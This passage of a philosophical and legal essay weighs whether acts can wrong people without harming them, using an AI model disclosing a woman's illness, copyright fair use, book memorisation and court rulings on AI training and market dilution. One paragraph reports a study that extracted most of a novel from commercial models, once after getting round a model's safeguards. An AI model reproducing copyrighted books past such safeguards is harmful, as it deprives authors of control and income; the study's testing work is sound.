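Suppose the two findings are the same. Mestre still has his data and drafts, but he can no longer be the first to announce the pattern. He may also miss out on credit, though Anthropic could fix that by citing him. Whether he lost control of his work is a separate question. If Anthropic's reply is correct and the agents found the pattern independently, he lost the chance to be first just as he would have if another university had published before him. Scientists are often disappointed when this happens, but they don't usually think the faster team has taken anything from them.

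If his conversations did inform the search, he lost control of his drafts as well. That would have been true even if the agents had found nothing and he had published first. Being beaten to the announcement is therefore weak evidence of whether anyone used his work. Some biologists regard spotting an odd cluster of genes and repeats as the easy part, and think the real discovery is finding out what it does. If they are right, he could still be first to make the more valuable discovery.

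### When dislike counts as injury

If unwanted use is a loss, people who simply hate what others are doing may be able to claim a loss too. Stern imagines a restaurant owner who would like to deny air conditioning in August to supporters of a candidate she finds repugnant. Her desire conflicts with theirs just as R.E.M.'s conflicted with the campaign's. Gordon would give no weight to her disapproval, but someone who counts the musicians' objections needs a reason to ignore hers.

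Stern does not say that the law should satisfy her, only that economists normally take people's preferences as they find them, so anyone who leaves some out should admit it and explain why. He considers one explanation from John Locke, who wrote that no one could think himself injured because another man drank from a river with plenty of water left. This suggests that a desire merely to exclude others deserves no weight. Stern answers that people now see value in leaving some things unused, and that it is hard to tell which desires are merely to exclude. Someone might withhold information because it is private, because it is embarrassing, or because the recipient would use it to exploit vulnerable people.

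Stern says a theory that separates good reasons for exclusion from bad ones may be possible, but he does not supply one. He has shown that his opponents leave out some preferences without saying so, but his definition still makes the restaurant owner's complaint as good as the band's.

Feinberg's definition does more to separate these cases. He distinguished offence from harm, and the restaurant owner has no obvious stake in whether strangers keep cool. The woman has a stake in who knows about her illness, because what others know affects how she lives among them. The musicians also have a stake if listeners might take a song played at a rally as an endorsement.

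One awkward case is an accurate but hostile review, which may set back a novelist's interest in her reputation. For the purposes of the criminal law, Feinberg counted a setback as harm only if it also violated the person's rights. Fair criticism violates no right, so the reviewer does not harm her in that sense. This seems right, but it depends on a judgement about rights rather than on how much the novelist lost.

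### The lost licence fee

Rights also matter when the loss is money. Suppose a developer copies a novel without permission, and the novelist says she has lost a $500 licence fee. She has a good claim to the money if the developer needed her permission, but if the law allowed the copying for free, she was never owed a fee. So she can't use the missing fee to prove that the developer needed permission, because the fee was due only if permission was needed.

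This circularity has long troubled American courts when they apply *fair use*, the doctrine that permits some unlicensed uses of copyrighted works. Judges consider, among other things, how a use affects the market for the original. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, a 1995 case about photocopying journal articles, the majority suggested that new systems for buying permission had made older ideas of reasonable photocopying irrelevant. *Fair Use Markets* (Gordon, 2011) discusses this case alongside later decisions in which the same appeals court took a different approach. In a 2006 decision, the judges refused to count licence fees the defendant could have paid as harm to the market. If courts always counted such fees, publishers could narrow fair use just by offering licences. Judges have since met the same problem in lawsuits over AI training.

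In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), a parody case, the Supreme Court avoided the circular reasoning by arguing that copyright owners are unlikely to license criticism of their own work, so there was no licensing market to protect. Stern objects that some owners would surely license a parody for a high enough price. In his view, the court had already decided that the extra money an owner might charge to permit criticism should not count.

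Gordon argues that an available licence does not rule out fair use, but also that courts should not always ignore licence fees. Whether a defendant could have bought a licence is a question of fact, and so is whether the prospect of such fees encourages authors to write. Counting that encouragement need not be circular, because we can investigate it without first deciding who has the right to charge.

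But she thinks the incentives of readers and later authors matter too. She compares the problem to a railway whose sparks set fire to a farmer's hay. A farmer who can always recover the cost may stack hay too close to the track, while a railway that never has to pay may not bother to fit a cheap spark filter.

In *Copyright Harm, Foreseeability, and Fair Use* (2007), the legal scholar Christina Bohannan defines copyright harm in terms of incentives. Her definition covers any uncompensated violation of an exclusive right that would probably have had "a material effect" on a reasonable owner's decision, made beforehand, to create or distribute the work. Courts would infer harm when the use was foreseeable and require proof when it was less foreseeable. Defendants could also point to any extra sales their copying had brought the owner.

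Harm is easy to show when a paperback is pirated, because authors expect to earn money from paperbacks and some might not write without it. Someone who finished a novel in 1995 could hardly have expected fees for training language models, so she would have to prove that she had been harmed. Showing that a developer could have paid her would not be enough.

The test is harder to apply to a novelist who starts a book in 2026. She knows that some developers pay for books and may hope that they will pay for hers. How much she can reasonably expect depends partly on whether courts will make developers pay, which is the question they would be deciding in her lawsuit. The circularity may therefore return once people know about a new use.

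Bohannan's definition also leaves out most of the idea that losing control is a loss. She requires evidence that the copying replaced sales or licensing revenue, or was likely to, and she rejects claims based only on damage to a work's image. The disclosure of the woman's illness falls outside the definition because it infringes no copyright. Judge Pierre Leval, who also sees copyright as a system of incentives, called it "bizarre and contradictory" to deny fair use because an owner wants to keep a work from the public entirely. Such an owner has no sales to lose, and Leval would leave privacy protection to privacy law.

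Stern, by contrast, sets aside the desire simply to be paid and relies on objections unrelated to money. A musician who would let any campaign play a song for a fee may have lost something by Bohannan's test, but Stern does not rest his case on this kind of conflict. A musician who would refuse the campaign at any price does have the kind of conflict Stern relies on, but may have suffered no copyright harm under Bohannan's definition.

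## The view that people can be wronged without being harmed

Feinberg needed the idea of a right to explain why a fair but hostile review does not harm a novelist, and judges needed it to decide whether an unpaid licence fee was a loss. Some philosophers conclude that rights matter in themselves, and that one person can wrong another without setting back any of the other's interests.

The best-known argument for this view comes from the philosopher Arthur Ripstein's *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006). Someone enters your home while you are out, takes a nap in your bed and leaves. In Edwards's retelling in *Harm Principles*, nobody learns of the nap and it has no discernible effects. Ripstein says the intruder has wronged you but has not harmed you on any plausible account of harm. He was arguing against John Stuart Mill's *harm principle*, which permits society to use force against people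 only to prevent harm to others. Most liberals would want the law to forbid the nap, so Ripstein thinks Mill's principle misses a familiar kind of wrong.

Ripstein's explanation is that it is up to you how your things are used. Your complaint is not about the state of the sheets, so the intruder's care in leaving no trace is no defence. *As if it had never happened* (2007) gives a milder example, in which Ripstein wrongs you by cutting across your lawn without permission, though the damage is too slight to matter. In *Property and Sovereignty* (2017), he says that wronging people differs in kind from affecting them and does not depend on the size of the effect.

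### Gardner's doubts about the owner's authority

Ripstein describes an owner's rights as a form of authority. If an owner tells a visitor to leave, the visitor must leave, whether or not the owner has a good reason. In *Ripstein on Private Authority*, Gardner asks what justifies this authority.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that authority of any kind is normally legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already had good reason to do. Ripstein says this does not apply to owners, because until you decide who may use your bed, there is no independent fact about what other people should do with it, so your decision cannot guide them to one. Gardner replies that owners' authority still needs some justification, and he finds none in Ripstein's book *Private Wrongs*.

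Gardner thinks freedom, an obvious candidate for justifying ownership, counts both for and against it. An owner who fills her beautiful garden with junk and orders away the people who want to clear it uses her freedom to limit theirs. He sees no reason to assume that hers is generally worth more. In his view, the case for ownership depends mainly on whether the whole system of property leads people to treat things more wisely, and with less waste, pettiness and cruelty, than other systems would. If it does not, he thinks we should change the system, other things being equal.

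Ripstein objects that if property exists to get things used well, an owner who leaves land empty for years looks like an exception the rule tolerates, when owners are ordinarily free to do this. Gardner can accept the empty land because he judges the system as a whole, not each owner's decision. He can also agree that the intruder wronged you, because a good system of property may well forbid naps that do no damage. But on his account, owners would have little to complain about if their kind of ownership achieved little. This matters for information because people dispute how much owning it achieves.

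### From the bed to the book

You could not have slept properly in the bed while the intruder was there, but a reader who copies a chapter of a novel does not stop anyone else from using it. Ripstein's basic rule of property is that "if something is not yours, you must not interfere with it", and it is not obvious what would count as interfering with a novel.

Using someone's property wrongly may not require occupying it. According to a review of *Private Wrongs* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Ripstein distinguishes wrongly using someone's body or property from wrongly damaging it, and he counts trespass as a wrongful use. Suppose an advertiser projects a slogan onto the side of your house while you are away. The light takes up no room and leaves no mark, but the advertiser has still used your wall. This case is fairly easy because nobody doubts that the wall is yours. The reader's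 case is harder because we cannot assume that the sequence of words the reader used belongs to the novelist in the same way.

Copyright law treats copying much as property law treats trespass. Gordon (2009), in *Trespass-Copyright Parallels and the Harm-Benefit Distinction*, points out that neither a landowner nor a copyright owner has to prove harm or show that the defendant behaved unreasonably. An honest mistake is no excuse in either case. In 1976, an American court held in a case about a George Harrison song that even subconscious copying infringes copyright. So lawyers already recognise copying as a wrong even when it causes no loss, subject to exceptions such as fair use.

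Gordon thinks they should reconsider. An intruder in a house can easily disturb someone's private life, whereas a person who copies a work may be "a thousand miles from the owner", as Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1908. Enforcing copyright strictly may even threaten privacy, because so much copying happens in people's homes. Markets also correct mistakes about land more reliably than mistakes about copyright. If an owner wastes a field, someone with a better use for it can offer to buy it, but a critic often cannot buy permission to quote, and the value of criticism rarely turns into money.

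Gordon adds a new argument about owners' motivation, which is that people tend to work harder to avoid losses than to make equivalent gains. In experiments, people who receive a university coffee mug often value it more than an identical one they would have to buy. Working harder to avoid a loss can be rational, since losses tend to disrupt other things. Someone whose flat burns down has to find a new home and may fall behind at work. Landowners pay attention to other people's use of land because it often threatens them with a loss. Other people's use of a song often takes nothing from its owner, who then has less reason to seek out and license valuable uses. Gordon admits that this is partly speculation. Overconfidence might cancel out the fear of loss, or might lead authors to demand too much for a licence.

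Most of these arguments are about whether control leads to good use, so Ripstein could say they don't bear on whether a copier wrongs the owner. But if Gardner is right, an owner's authority depends on arguments of this sort. Gordon also argues from fairness, without relying on results. She imagines copyright owners charging a couple an exorbitant sum to have a popular song played at their wedding, after the couple has adopted it as their own. In her view, the owners' right to control what people do with the song may be weaker because they sent it out to become part of people's lives.

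People who accept strict protection for physical property may not want it for copyright. Dorfman and Jacob (2011), in *Copyright as Tort*, grant for the sake of argument that efficiency and equal freedom justify strict rules against trespass. They contend that the same considerations justify only much weaker rules against copying, mainly because of ordinary facts about human life rather than because copying is non-rival. For example, Gordon mentions that the boundaries of land are easier to see. A cyclist can avoid trespassing by staying on public roads, but a songwriter has no comparable way to avoid copying every tune they half remember.

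The nap is a convincing example of a wrong without a loss, but it doesn't show that copying is another. We need a separate reason to think the novelist has a claim over what the reader does with the words. The case of the woman with the illness needs a different reason, since her diagnosis is not her property in any ordinary sense. Philosophers discussing privacy often use the example of a watcher nobody discovers.

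### Harmless wrongs in research on algorithms

Researchers who study AI's effects usually write about harm, but according to *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark, 2024), the overwhelming majority of articles on algorithmic harm never define it, and those that do tend to merge it with wrongdoing. The paper cites two others that borrow Feinberg's definition of harm but restrict it to *wrongful* setbacks. It reports no systematic count, so "overwhelming majority" is the researchers' own reading of the field. Feinberg himself used the restricted sense when discussing the criminal law, which makes the merger more understandable.

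They argue that researchers who merge the ideas of harm and wrong overlook wrongs that harm nobody, as well as harms that wrong nobody, such as a justified redundancy that a company's software recommended. The main example, adapted from the ethicist John Banja, is a qualified job seeker who applies to two companies. Company A's hiring algorithm rejects her because she belongs to a legally protected group. Company B offers her a job, which she gladly accepts. She disliked Company A and would have turned down an offer from it anyway. Company A has wronged her by discriminating against her, but has not necessarily harmed her.

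A defender of the counterfactual account might argue that the applicant did lose something, because she could have used an offer from Company A to ask Company B for a higher salary. But the discrimination seems no more acceptable if Company B never negotiates. The example is persuasive partly because hardly anyone disputes the right at stake, whereas many people dispute whether an author has a right against imitation.

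Another of their examples is less convincing. A hospital system used an algorithm that judged how ill patients were by the cost of their care, and so gave Black patients less extra help than they needed. Diberardino and colleagues say that the system also wronged the white patients, although it benefited them, because it treated everyone involved unjustly. It is hard to see which of the white patients' claims the hospital violated. Perhaps they could object to receiving an unfair advantage, but that is a weaker complaint than the job seeker's.

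Diberardino and colleagues set two requirements for distinguishing harms from wrongs. The first is to treat both as dependent on context. A cook who cuts her finger has normally just been harmed, but if her employer runs an unsafe kitchen, the employer may have wronged her. The second is to consult a wide range of the people affected, since designers may not recognise what they have never experienced. A designer who has always trusted doctors might not foresee that vaccine passports would exclude people whose communities have good historical reasons for distrust.

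Both requirements help with the three cases about AI models. Whether the model wrongs the woman depends on whether she has already spoken publicly about her illness, and a developer that consulted only its engineers might underestimate how much patients mind. Consultation helps less when the people affected disagree. Novelists, readers and parodists could all tell a developer what they want, but the developer would still have to decide which of their objections amount to claims.

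They advise designers to avoid wrongful harms first, and then foreseeable, systematic ones. Harmless wrongs are not in this ranking and fall only under a stricter rule, that designers should not create a system at all if it can reasonably be expected to wrong someone. The rule makes sense for a hiring tool that discriminates, but it would forbid general-purpose language models altogether, because a model that answers millions of questions will almost certainly disclose something it should not.

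### Kantian, contractualist and virtue theories

Philosophers who do not judge acts only by their results can explain in several ways why a harmless act can be wrong. Kantians start from Immanuel Kant's principle that we must never treat people merely as means to our own ends. A Kantian can object to the model's answer about the woman, even if she never suffers for it, because the answer uses her to satisfy a stranger's curiosity without regard to whether she would agree.

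Kant based copyright on protecting someone who "speaks to the public in his own name", as Dorfman and Jacob note, rather than on property. In an essay of 1785 he argued that a pirate publisher makes the author speak to the public without the author's authority. That fits a developer that supplies chapters to anyone who asks better than it fits one curious reader. Kant also thought that someone could publish a reworked book under their own name if they had changed it so much that it would be wrong to attribute it to the original author. By that reasoning, new stories in an author's style wrong the author only if somebody passes them off as the author's work.

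*Contractualists* such as T. M. Scanlon hold that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for living together. To test a principle, they compare individuals' objections to it, without adding up benefits across people. If anyone could pass on a diagnosis to anyone who was curious, we would all find it harder to confide in a doctor, whereas a ban would burden the curious very little. Patients could therefore reasonably reject a principle that allowed such disclosures, and the woman has a complaint even if this one did not harm her.

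Comparing individuals also favours the novelist more than adding up benefits does. In the example of the free copies, the author's $400 loss outweighs any one reader's $1 of enjoyment. If people who would never have paid could be identified, novelists would have less reason to reject a principle that allowed only those people to copy. A ban on imitating styles would burden every later writer, so an author would need a serious objection to imitation, such as losing their living, to justify the ban.

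A *virtue ethicist* mainly asks what a person of good character would do. Someone who looks up a named woman's medical history out of idle interest is prying, whatever the consequences. The reader of the chapter may be a little inconsiderate but is not obviously greedy, since a decent person might read the same chapter in a library. Many writers learn by imitation, and imitation shows bad character mainly when they are dishonest about it. But prying can be a fault in the stranger without giving the woman a claim, so a virtue ethicist may condemn it without saying that anyone wronged her. It is also unclear whether to assess the character of the user, the developer or, if it has one, the model.

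### The taker's unearned gain

Another explanation is based on what the taker gained. Under the law of *unjust enrichment*, a person who unjustly gains at someone else's expense may have to give up the gain. Courts can also take away the profits from a wrong even when the victim has lost nothing.

Suppose the intruder had rented your bed to a tourist for $80 while you were away, then washed the sheets. You would have no loss to be compensated for, but if a court awarded you his profit, you would end up $80 better off than if he had stayed at home. Ripstein argues that this is less odd than it looks, because damages for a loss put the victim back where they would have been without the wrong, and damages based on gain do the same to the wrongdoer. The judges in the Kentucky cave case took a similar approach.

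This seems to fit a developer that charges for access to a model that reproduces novels. In earlier work, Gordon explored unjust enrichment as a model for regulating copying and proposed asking whether the person suing was already serving the copier's customers or was about to. A novelist who sells e-books would pass this test. An author with no plans to write more stories would find it harder to claim the profits from imitations.

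The idea is least useful in the case of the woman with the illness. The stranger gained a fact of no practical value, and the developer would have earned its subscription fee whatever the model answered, yet many people would find her complaint the most compelling of the three. It is also not always unjust to gain from someone else's effort. A café that opens beside a popular theatre profits from the theatre's audience but owes the theatre nothing. We cannot call a gain unjust until we know whether the taker was entitled to it, so the size of the gain is better evidence of what a wrongdoer should pay than of whether there was a wrong.

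### Whether every wrong is also a harm

Feinberg accepted that harmless wrongs exist but thought them rare. He wrote that there are "few wrongs that are not to some extent harms", in a passage quoted by Diberardino and colleagues. He would not have counted the nap as an exception. According to Edwards, Feinberg held that a trespass can set back a landowner's interest even if the landowner never notices.

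We can extend this to every right by changing the baseline. If we compare what happened to you with what you were entitled to, rather than with what would have happened otherwise, any violation of your rights leaves you worse off in at least one respect. You were entitled to decide who slept in your bed, and the intruder decided instead. The legal philosopher Antony Duff objects that repeatedly adjusting the definition of harm in this way makes the harm principle "vacuous". If we call an act harmful only because we have already judged it wrong, calling it harmful adds nothing. A grader who used this baseline to score a model's answers would have to work out everyone's rights before looking for any harm.

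Edwards prefers to accept that the nap is harmless and defend a different version of the harm principle, which lets the state ban a harmless act if the ban would probably prevent harm. If the law permitted harmless trespass, more people would try it, and some would run into an owner they had thought was on holiday. Some homeowners would spend more on locks or feel less at ease at home. Edwards adds that even a careful intruder arguably creates a small risk of serious harm for no good reason. A developer could make the same argument about disclosing the woman's diagnosis.

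Duff and Ripstein think this explanation gives the wrong reason for the ban, because it appeals to what other intruders might do to other people, when your complaint is about what this one did to you. That is a fair criticism, though a developer might not care as long as the model keeps the secret. The difference would matter in practice if the developer could show that a certain kind of disclosure almost never led to harm. The woman would still have a claim, even though preventing harm would no longer justify a rule against that kind of disclosure.

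The case for requiring harm is also weaker when training a model than when writing criminal law. Edwards doubts that the state should stop trespassers who pose no risk, because arrests and convictions would harm them and their families. A model that declines to reveal a diagnosis inconveniences the person who asked, but it doesn't punish anyone. Someone could therefore accept the harm principle as a limit on punishment and still want models to avoid harmless wrongs.

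### Disagreement about rights

*What Does It Take to Trespass on a Person's Body?* (Douglas 2025) describes a doctor who secretly gives you an effective vaccine with no side effects. The doctor has infringed your right over your body, perhaps justifiably, without harming you. A developer that told its models to avoid wronging people would have to decide which acts people have claims against, and philosophers find this hard even for acts that affect the body.

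The scope of the right is much harder to define, and Douglas leaves the problem unsolved. Douglas suggests that people infringe the right when they touch someone, or significantly alter someone's body by means that do not pass through that person's mind. This definition leaves out a host who makes a sleeping guest's foot twitch by flashing lights that the guest registers only subconsciously, though this also seems to be an infringement. A broader definition may cover too much, including a woman who wears perfume on a date to make her companion feel attracted to her, or someone who raises a neighbour's stress hormones by truthfully warning him about an escaped lion.

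People also disagree about land. The law allows a sailor caught in a storm to tie up at a stranger's dock but may make the sailor pay for any damage. Oberdiek (2024), in *The Trouble with Trespass*, argues that people who enter property out of necessity should not be liable to its owner. Rights in creative work are even less settled. Gordon's *Copyright Owners' Putative Interests in Privacy, Reputation, and Control* responds to the legal scholar Patrick Goold's proposal that copyright infringement is five separate wrongs under one name. If Goold is right, copyright infringement may be too crude a test of whether the curious reader wronged the novelist.

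This is a serious difficulty, but a developer cannot avoid it by telling its models to prevent only harm, because judgements about harm often depend on entitlements too, as they did with Alice's golf clubs. People also disagree more about some cases than others. Kantians and contractualists both conclude that the model wronged the woman, and a virtue ethicist would at least condemn the prying, so a developer could forbid the disclosure without choosing between their theories. The imitated stories would be harder to make a rule about, because people who share a theory can still disagree about whether an author has any claim to a style.

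## Whether reproducing creative work costs its makers anything

Of the three cases, the printed chapter's cost is the easiest to estimate, because novelists earn royalties and keep records of them. But a model can reduce a novel's sales by reproducing it only if the model has memorized enough of the book to be worth reading.

### How a model comes to hold a book

Developers train a language model by giving it text and adjusting its *parameters*, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it assigns a higher probability to each next *token*, which is a word or piece of a word. The model learns only general patterns from most text, but if the same passage appears many times, the adjustments add up until the exact wording becomes the most likely continuation of the passage's opening. Engineers call this *memorisation*. The model can then produce the words in order, even though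 it doesn't store the text as a file. Famous books are the most likely to be memorised because people quote and copy them all over the web, and large models memorise more than small ones.

The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a small difference per token becomes a large difference over the passage. A model that gives each correct token a 90% chance will reproduce a 50-token passage about once in 200 attempts. At 99% per token, it will succeed about 60% of the time.

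*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) compares how likely 14 models, whose parameters anyone can download, are to reproduce text from 200 books. Most models had memorised little of most books, but two of Meta's models, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, appeared to have memorised most of several books and all of some. For 42% of the first Harry Potter novel, Llama 3.1 70B was more likely than not to reproduce the next 50 tokens exactly. For *Sandman Slim*, a 2009 fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, the figure was 0.13%. A model can also memorise a famous passage from other pages that quote it, even if its developers never trained it on the whole book.

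Companies that sell access to a model can add safeguards against reciting books. Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models from 2025, all of them now old. They recovered about 77% of one Harry Potter novel, nearly word for word, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from xAI's Grok 3. They recovered 96% from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only after getting around its safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced 4% before refusing to continue.

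These figures measure what a determined tester can get out of a model, which may be far more than ordinary users ever receive. Someone who wants to read Harry Potter for free has easier ways to do it. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026), a law professor's submission to a court in New York, argues that judges should look at what models produce under realistic conditions. That seems right if the question is how many sales an author has lost, but less obviously right if the complaint is that the developer made a copy at all.

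### The fourth factor

American copyright owners can show infringement without proving a loss, but loss becomes relevant when the copier claims fair use. Judges then weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the work's market or value. Under the first, they mainly ask whether the use is *transformative*, meaning it serves a different purpose from the original. Judge Stephanos Bibas, who decided an early AI case in Delaware in February 2025, called the fourth factor "the single most important element of fair use", according to the law firm FKKS. Another firm, Klehr, notes that he ranked the first factor second.

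The fourth fair use factor looks like the counterfactual account applied to a market, since judges compare the copyright owner's position with and without the copying. But since *Campbell*, the parody case, they have also asked what would happen if many people did what the defendant did, which is close to the question a rule consequentialist would ask. A reader who copied a novel therefore can't win on this factor just by proving that they would never have bought it.

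Under copyright law, a lost sale counts as harm only if the buyer took the copy as a replacement for the original. In *Campbell*, the Supreme Court accepted that a savage parody might destroy demand for the original, as a bad review might, but held that copyright does not protect against this.

Someone can also copy a great deal without causing a great loss. Stanford Fair Use's *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UPCODES Inc* summarises a case about a company that copied and published, in full, technical standards which governments had made part of the law. The trial judge found the full copying reasonable because the law included the standards in full, and thought the effect on the market "at best equivocal". An appeals court upheld the refusal to order the company to stop.

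### Lost sales

The simplest market harm is *market substitution*, in which a buyer takes the copy or imitation instead of the original. In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled in cases against developers that had trained models on books without permission. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that the training was fair use but building a library of pirated books was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reports. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta.

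Neither group of plaintiffs could point to readers who had got their books from a model. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* did not claim that Claude had given infringing copies to users. In *Kadrey*, testers could not get Llama to produce more than about 50 words of any plaintiff's book. The tiny figure for *Sandman Slim*, which Richard Kadrey wrote, fits that result. The figure for Harry Potter suggests that J. K. Rowling would have had stronger evidence that a model could reproduce her work.

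Song lyrics are a better test than novels because they are short enough for a model to give a user the whole text in one answer. Universal, Concord and ABKCO have asked a California judge to rule that Anthropic infringed the copyright in the lyrics of 499 songs, both by training Claude on them and through Claude's answers, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Anthropic replied that the training was fair use and that users, not the company, cause any lyrics to appear (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026).

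Hardly anyone buys lyrics on their own, but many lyrics websites pay publishers for licences, so the publishers could lose money if people asked Claude instead. At one hearing the judge seemed open to the idea that training on lyrics, and even "mash-up" lyrics written by the model, might be fair use (Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). At another she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about which kinds of output were in dispute (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). A judge has also dismissed publishers' claims over more than 20,000 other songs, though the publishers may amend their complaint (Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).

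The same issue arises when a chatbot fetches a news article from the web while answering. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told a New York court in October 2026 that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not (Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Newspapers could plausibly lose sales to such answers, because someone who has just read an article in a chatbot's answer has little reason to visit the newspaper's site.

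The clearest finding of substitution so far concerns a search engine that generated no text. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, built it to answer legal questions with passages from court opinions. To train it, contractors wrote about 25,000 practice questions with graded answers, basing many on *headnotes*, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters's rival service, Westlaw. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that this use of 2,243 headnotes was not fair use. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that ROSS "aspired to be a direct competitor", and some law firms had already switched.

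ROSS never showed its customers a headnote and argued that this made its use different from Westlaw's, but the judges looked at the training's purpose, which was to help lawyers find relevant law. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), the market factor went against ROSS because it was building a substitute for Westlaw.

It is harder to say how much of Westlaw's loss came from the copying. ROSS could have written its questions from some ten million court opinions that nobody owned, but it used the headnotes because they were quicker. According to Brinsa, the judges answered that "ease is not a justification for copying". But if ROSS could have built the same product without the headnotes, the same law firms might have switched a little later. In that case, by the but-for test, the copying cost Thomson Reuters only the sales that ROSS made by arriving sooner. The rest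 of the loss came from ordinary competition, which harms a rival without wronging it.

Montgomery-Reeves described the dispute as an ordinary copyright case, and the court stressed that it was not about generative AI. But lawyers expect others to test the court's reasoning in the pending cases, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

### Lost licence fees

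An author who has lost no sales may still say that the developer should have paid for a licence. This claim is circular if it assumes that the developer needed one, and both San Francisco judges refused to count fees for training as market harm. Four months earlier, by contrast, Judge Bibas had recognised a potential market for AI training data that ROSS's copying threatened. On appeal, Thomson Reuters claimed lost subscribers as well as lost licence revenue, though the judges spent much of the hearing on whether ROSS had built a substitute (Ritti and Whitford (2026), in *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability*).

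The US Copyright Office, which advises Congress, concluded in a May 2025 report that some AI training would be fair use and some would not, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes. The report took a middle position on lost licence fees, counting them as harm where a market for licences exists or is likely to develop.

The same argument is now before Judge Sidney Stein in New York, in the combined lawsuits of the Authors Guild, The New York Times and others against OpenAI and Microsoft. He has accepted 56 briefs from outside groups and individuals, some filed jointly (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The US government supports OpenAI's fair use defence. Stein had not ruled by mid-November 2026.

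The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, told Stein that robust markets for training licences already exist. Sag replied that owners have no right to control the market for transformative uses. Sag added that developers sign some deals to get access to material or to avoid lawsuits, so those deals do not show that a wider market exists, and that nobody could license content on the scale of the internet.

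Sag's point about deals is a good one, because a developer facing a lawsuit may pay to end it, which makes the price poor evidence of what it would pay if the law were clearly on its side. The point about scale is stronger for billions of web pages than for novels, since a few large publishers control the rights to many novels. But neither point addresses the circularity in the opposing argument. Saying that owners can't control a transformative market assumes that the use was transformative enough to be free.

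Fees might also fail to protect the people who receive them. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) analyses a platform that sells both creators' work and its own AI-generated content. The platform earns less from creators' work than from AI content, so in the main version of the model it sells as much AI content as it can without driving a creator away. A payment that makes the creator more willing to stay therefore lets the platform sell more AI content. This result applies to one theoretical market, but it is a reason not to assume that a licence fee protects a creator's income.

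### Dilution by competing works

Suppose thousands of people use a model to write new novels, but nobody uses it to read existing ones. Each new book takes a few readers from human authors, who earn less even though no one has copied a page of their work for sale. Lawyers call this effect *market dilution*.

Chhabria thought that market dilution could decide many cases, and that it threatened unknown authors more than famous ones. He ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had presented no evidence of dilution. Two days earlier, Alsup had dismissed the idea, saying that the authors in his case might as well complain that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more competing books. Chhabria objected that a schoolchild cannot turn out countless books in almost no time. The Copyright Office had already endorsed dilution as a kind of market harm, while admitting that this was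 new territory.

| Decision or report | Lost sales | Lost licence fees | Dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ross*, trial court (February 2025) | Counted | Counted | Not at issue |
| Copyright Office (May 2025) | Counted | Counted if a market exists or is likely | Counted |
| *Bartz* (June 2025) | None from training | Not counted | Rejected |
| *Kadrey* (June 2025) | None shown | Not counted | Accepted in principle, not proved |

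A year later, the kind of evidence Chhabria had found missing began to appear. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, studied 14,419 self-published novels that went on sale on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. They ran the full text of each novel through an AI-writing detector and matched the books to daily sales data supplied by one of the five biggest publishers.

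About 20% of the books had substantial AI text, meaning the detector flagged more than a quarter of the book. These books made only 11.3% of the revenue, but their share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. A few did very well, including one that sold 80,431 copies and took in $643,000 before Amazon's cut.

Between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of books selling in a given quarter grew 19.2-fold while revenue grew only 8.9-fold, so the average selling book earned less than half as much. Some of this decline would have appeared without AI, because the sample includes no book released before 2023. It starts almost empty and gradually fills with older titles, and most books sell best when they are new.

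Chakrabarty and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, counting only revenue from each book's pre-orders and roughly its first three months on sale. Average revenue per book fell in six of eight genres between 2023 books and 2025 books. Among books with no detected AI text, it fell in seven of eight, so the addition of weak AI books was not the only reason for the drop. The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, which AI writing had reached later and to a lesser extent than the other genres. Revenue per book without AI text rose by 35% there.

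The exception is Chakrabarty and colleagues' main reason for thinking that the whole market was not simply in decline. It is suggestive, but it is only one genre, and genres differ in many other ways. Revenue per book had also risen in 2024 before it fell, and a surge of human self-publishers would have crowded the market too. Books without AI text held about 88% of the top 25 places where AI books were scarcest and 63% where they were most common, but this is partly because AI books would take more places wherever there were more of them, even if they sold no better than the rest. The researchers call their evidence associational, and it can't be used to work out how much any author lost.

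An earlier study by the economists Reimers and Waldfogel found that new book releases had almost tripled since 2022. Books flagged as AI-written, based on 1,000-word previews, had lower ratings and weaker sales than the others. This is consistent with the evidence of dilution, since many books that each sell badly can together still take many readers.

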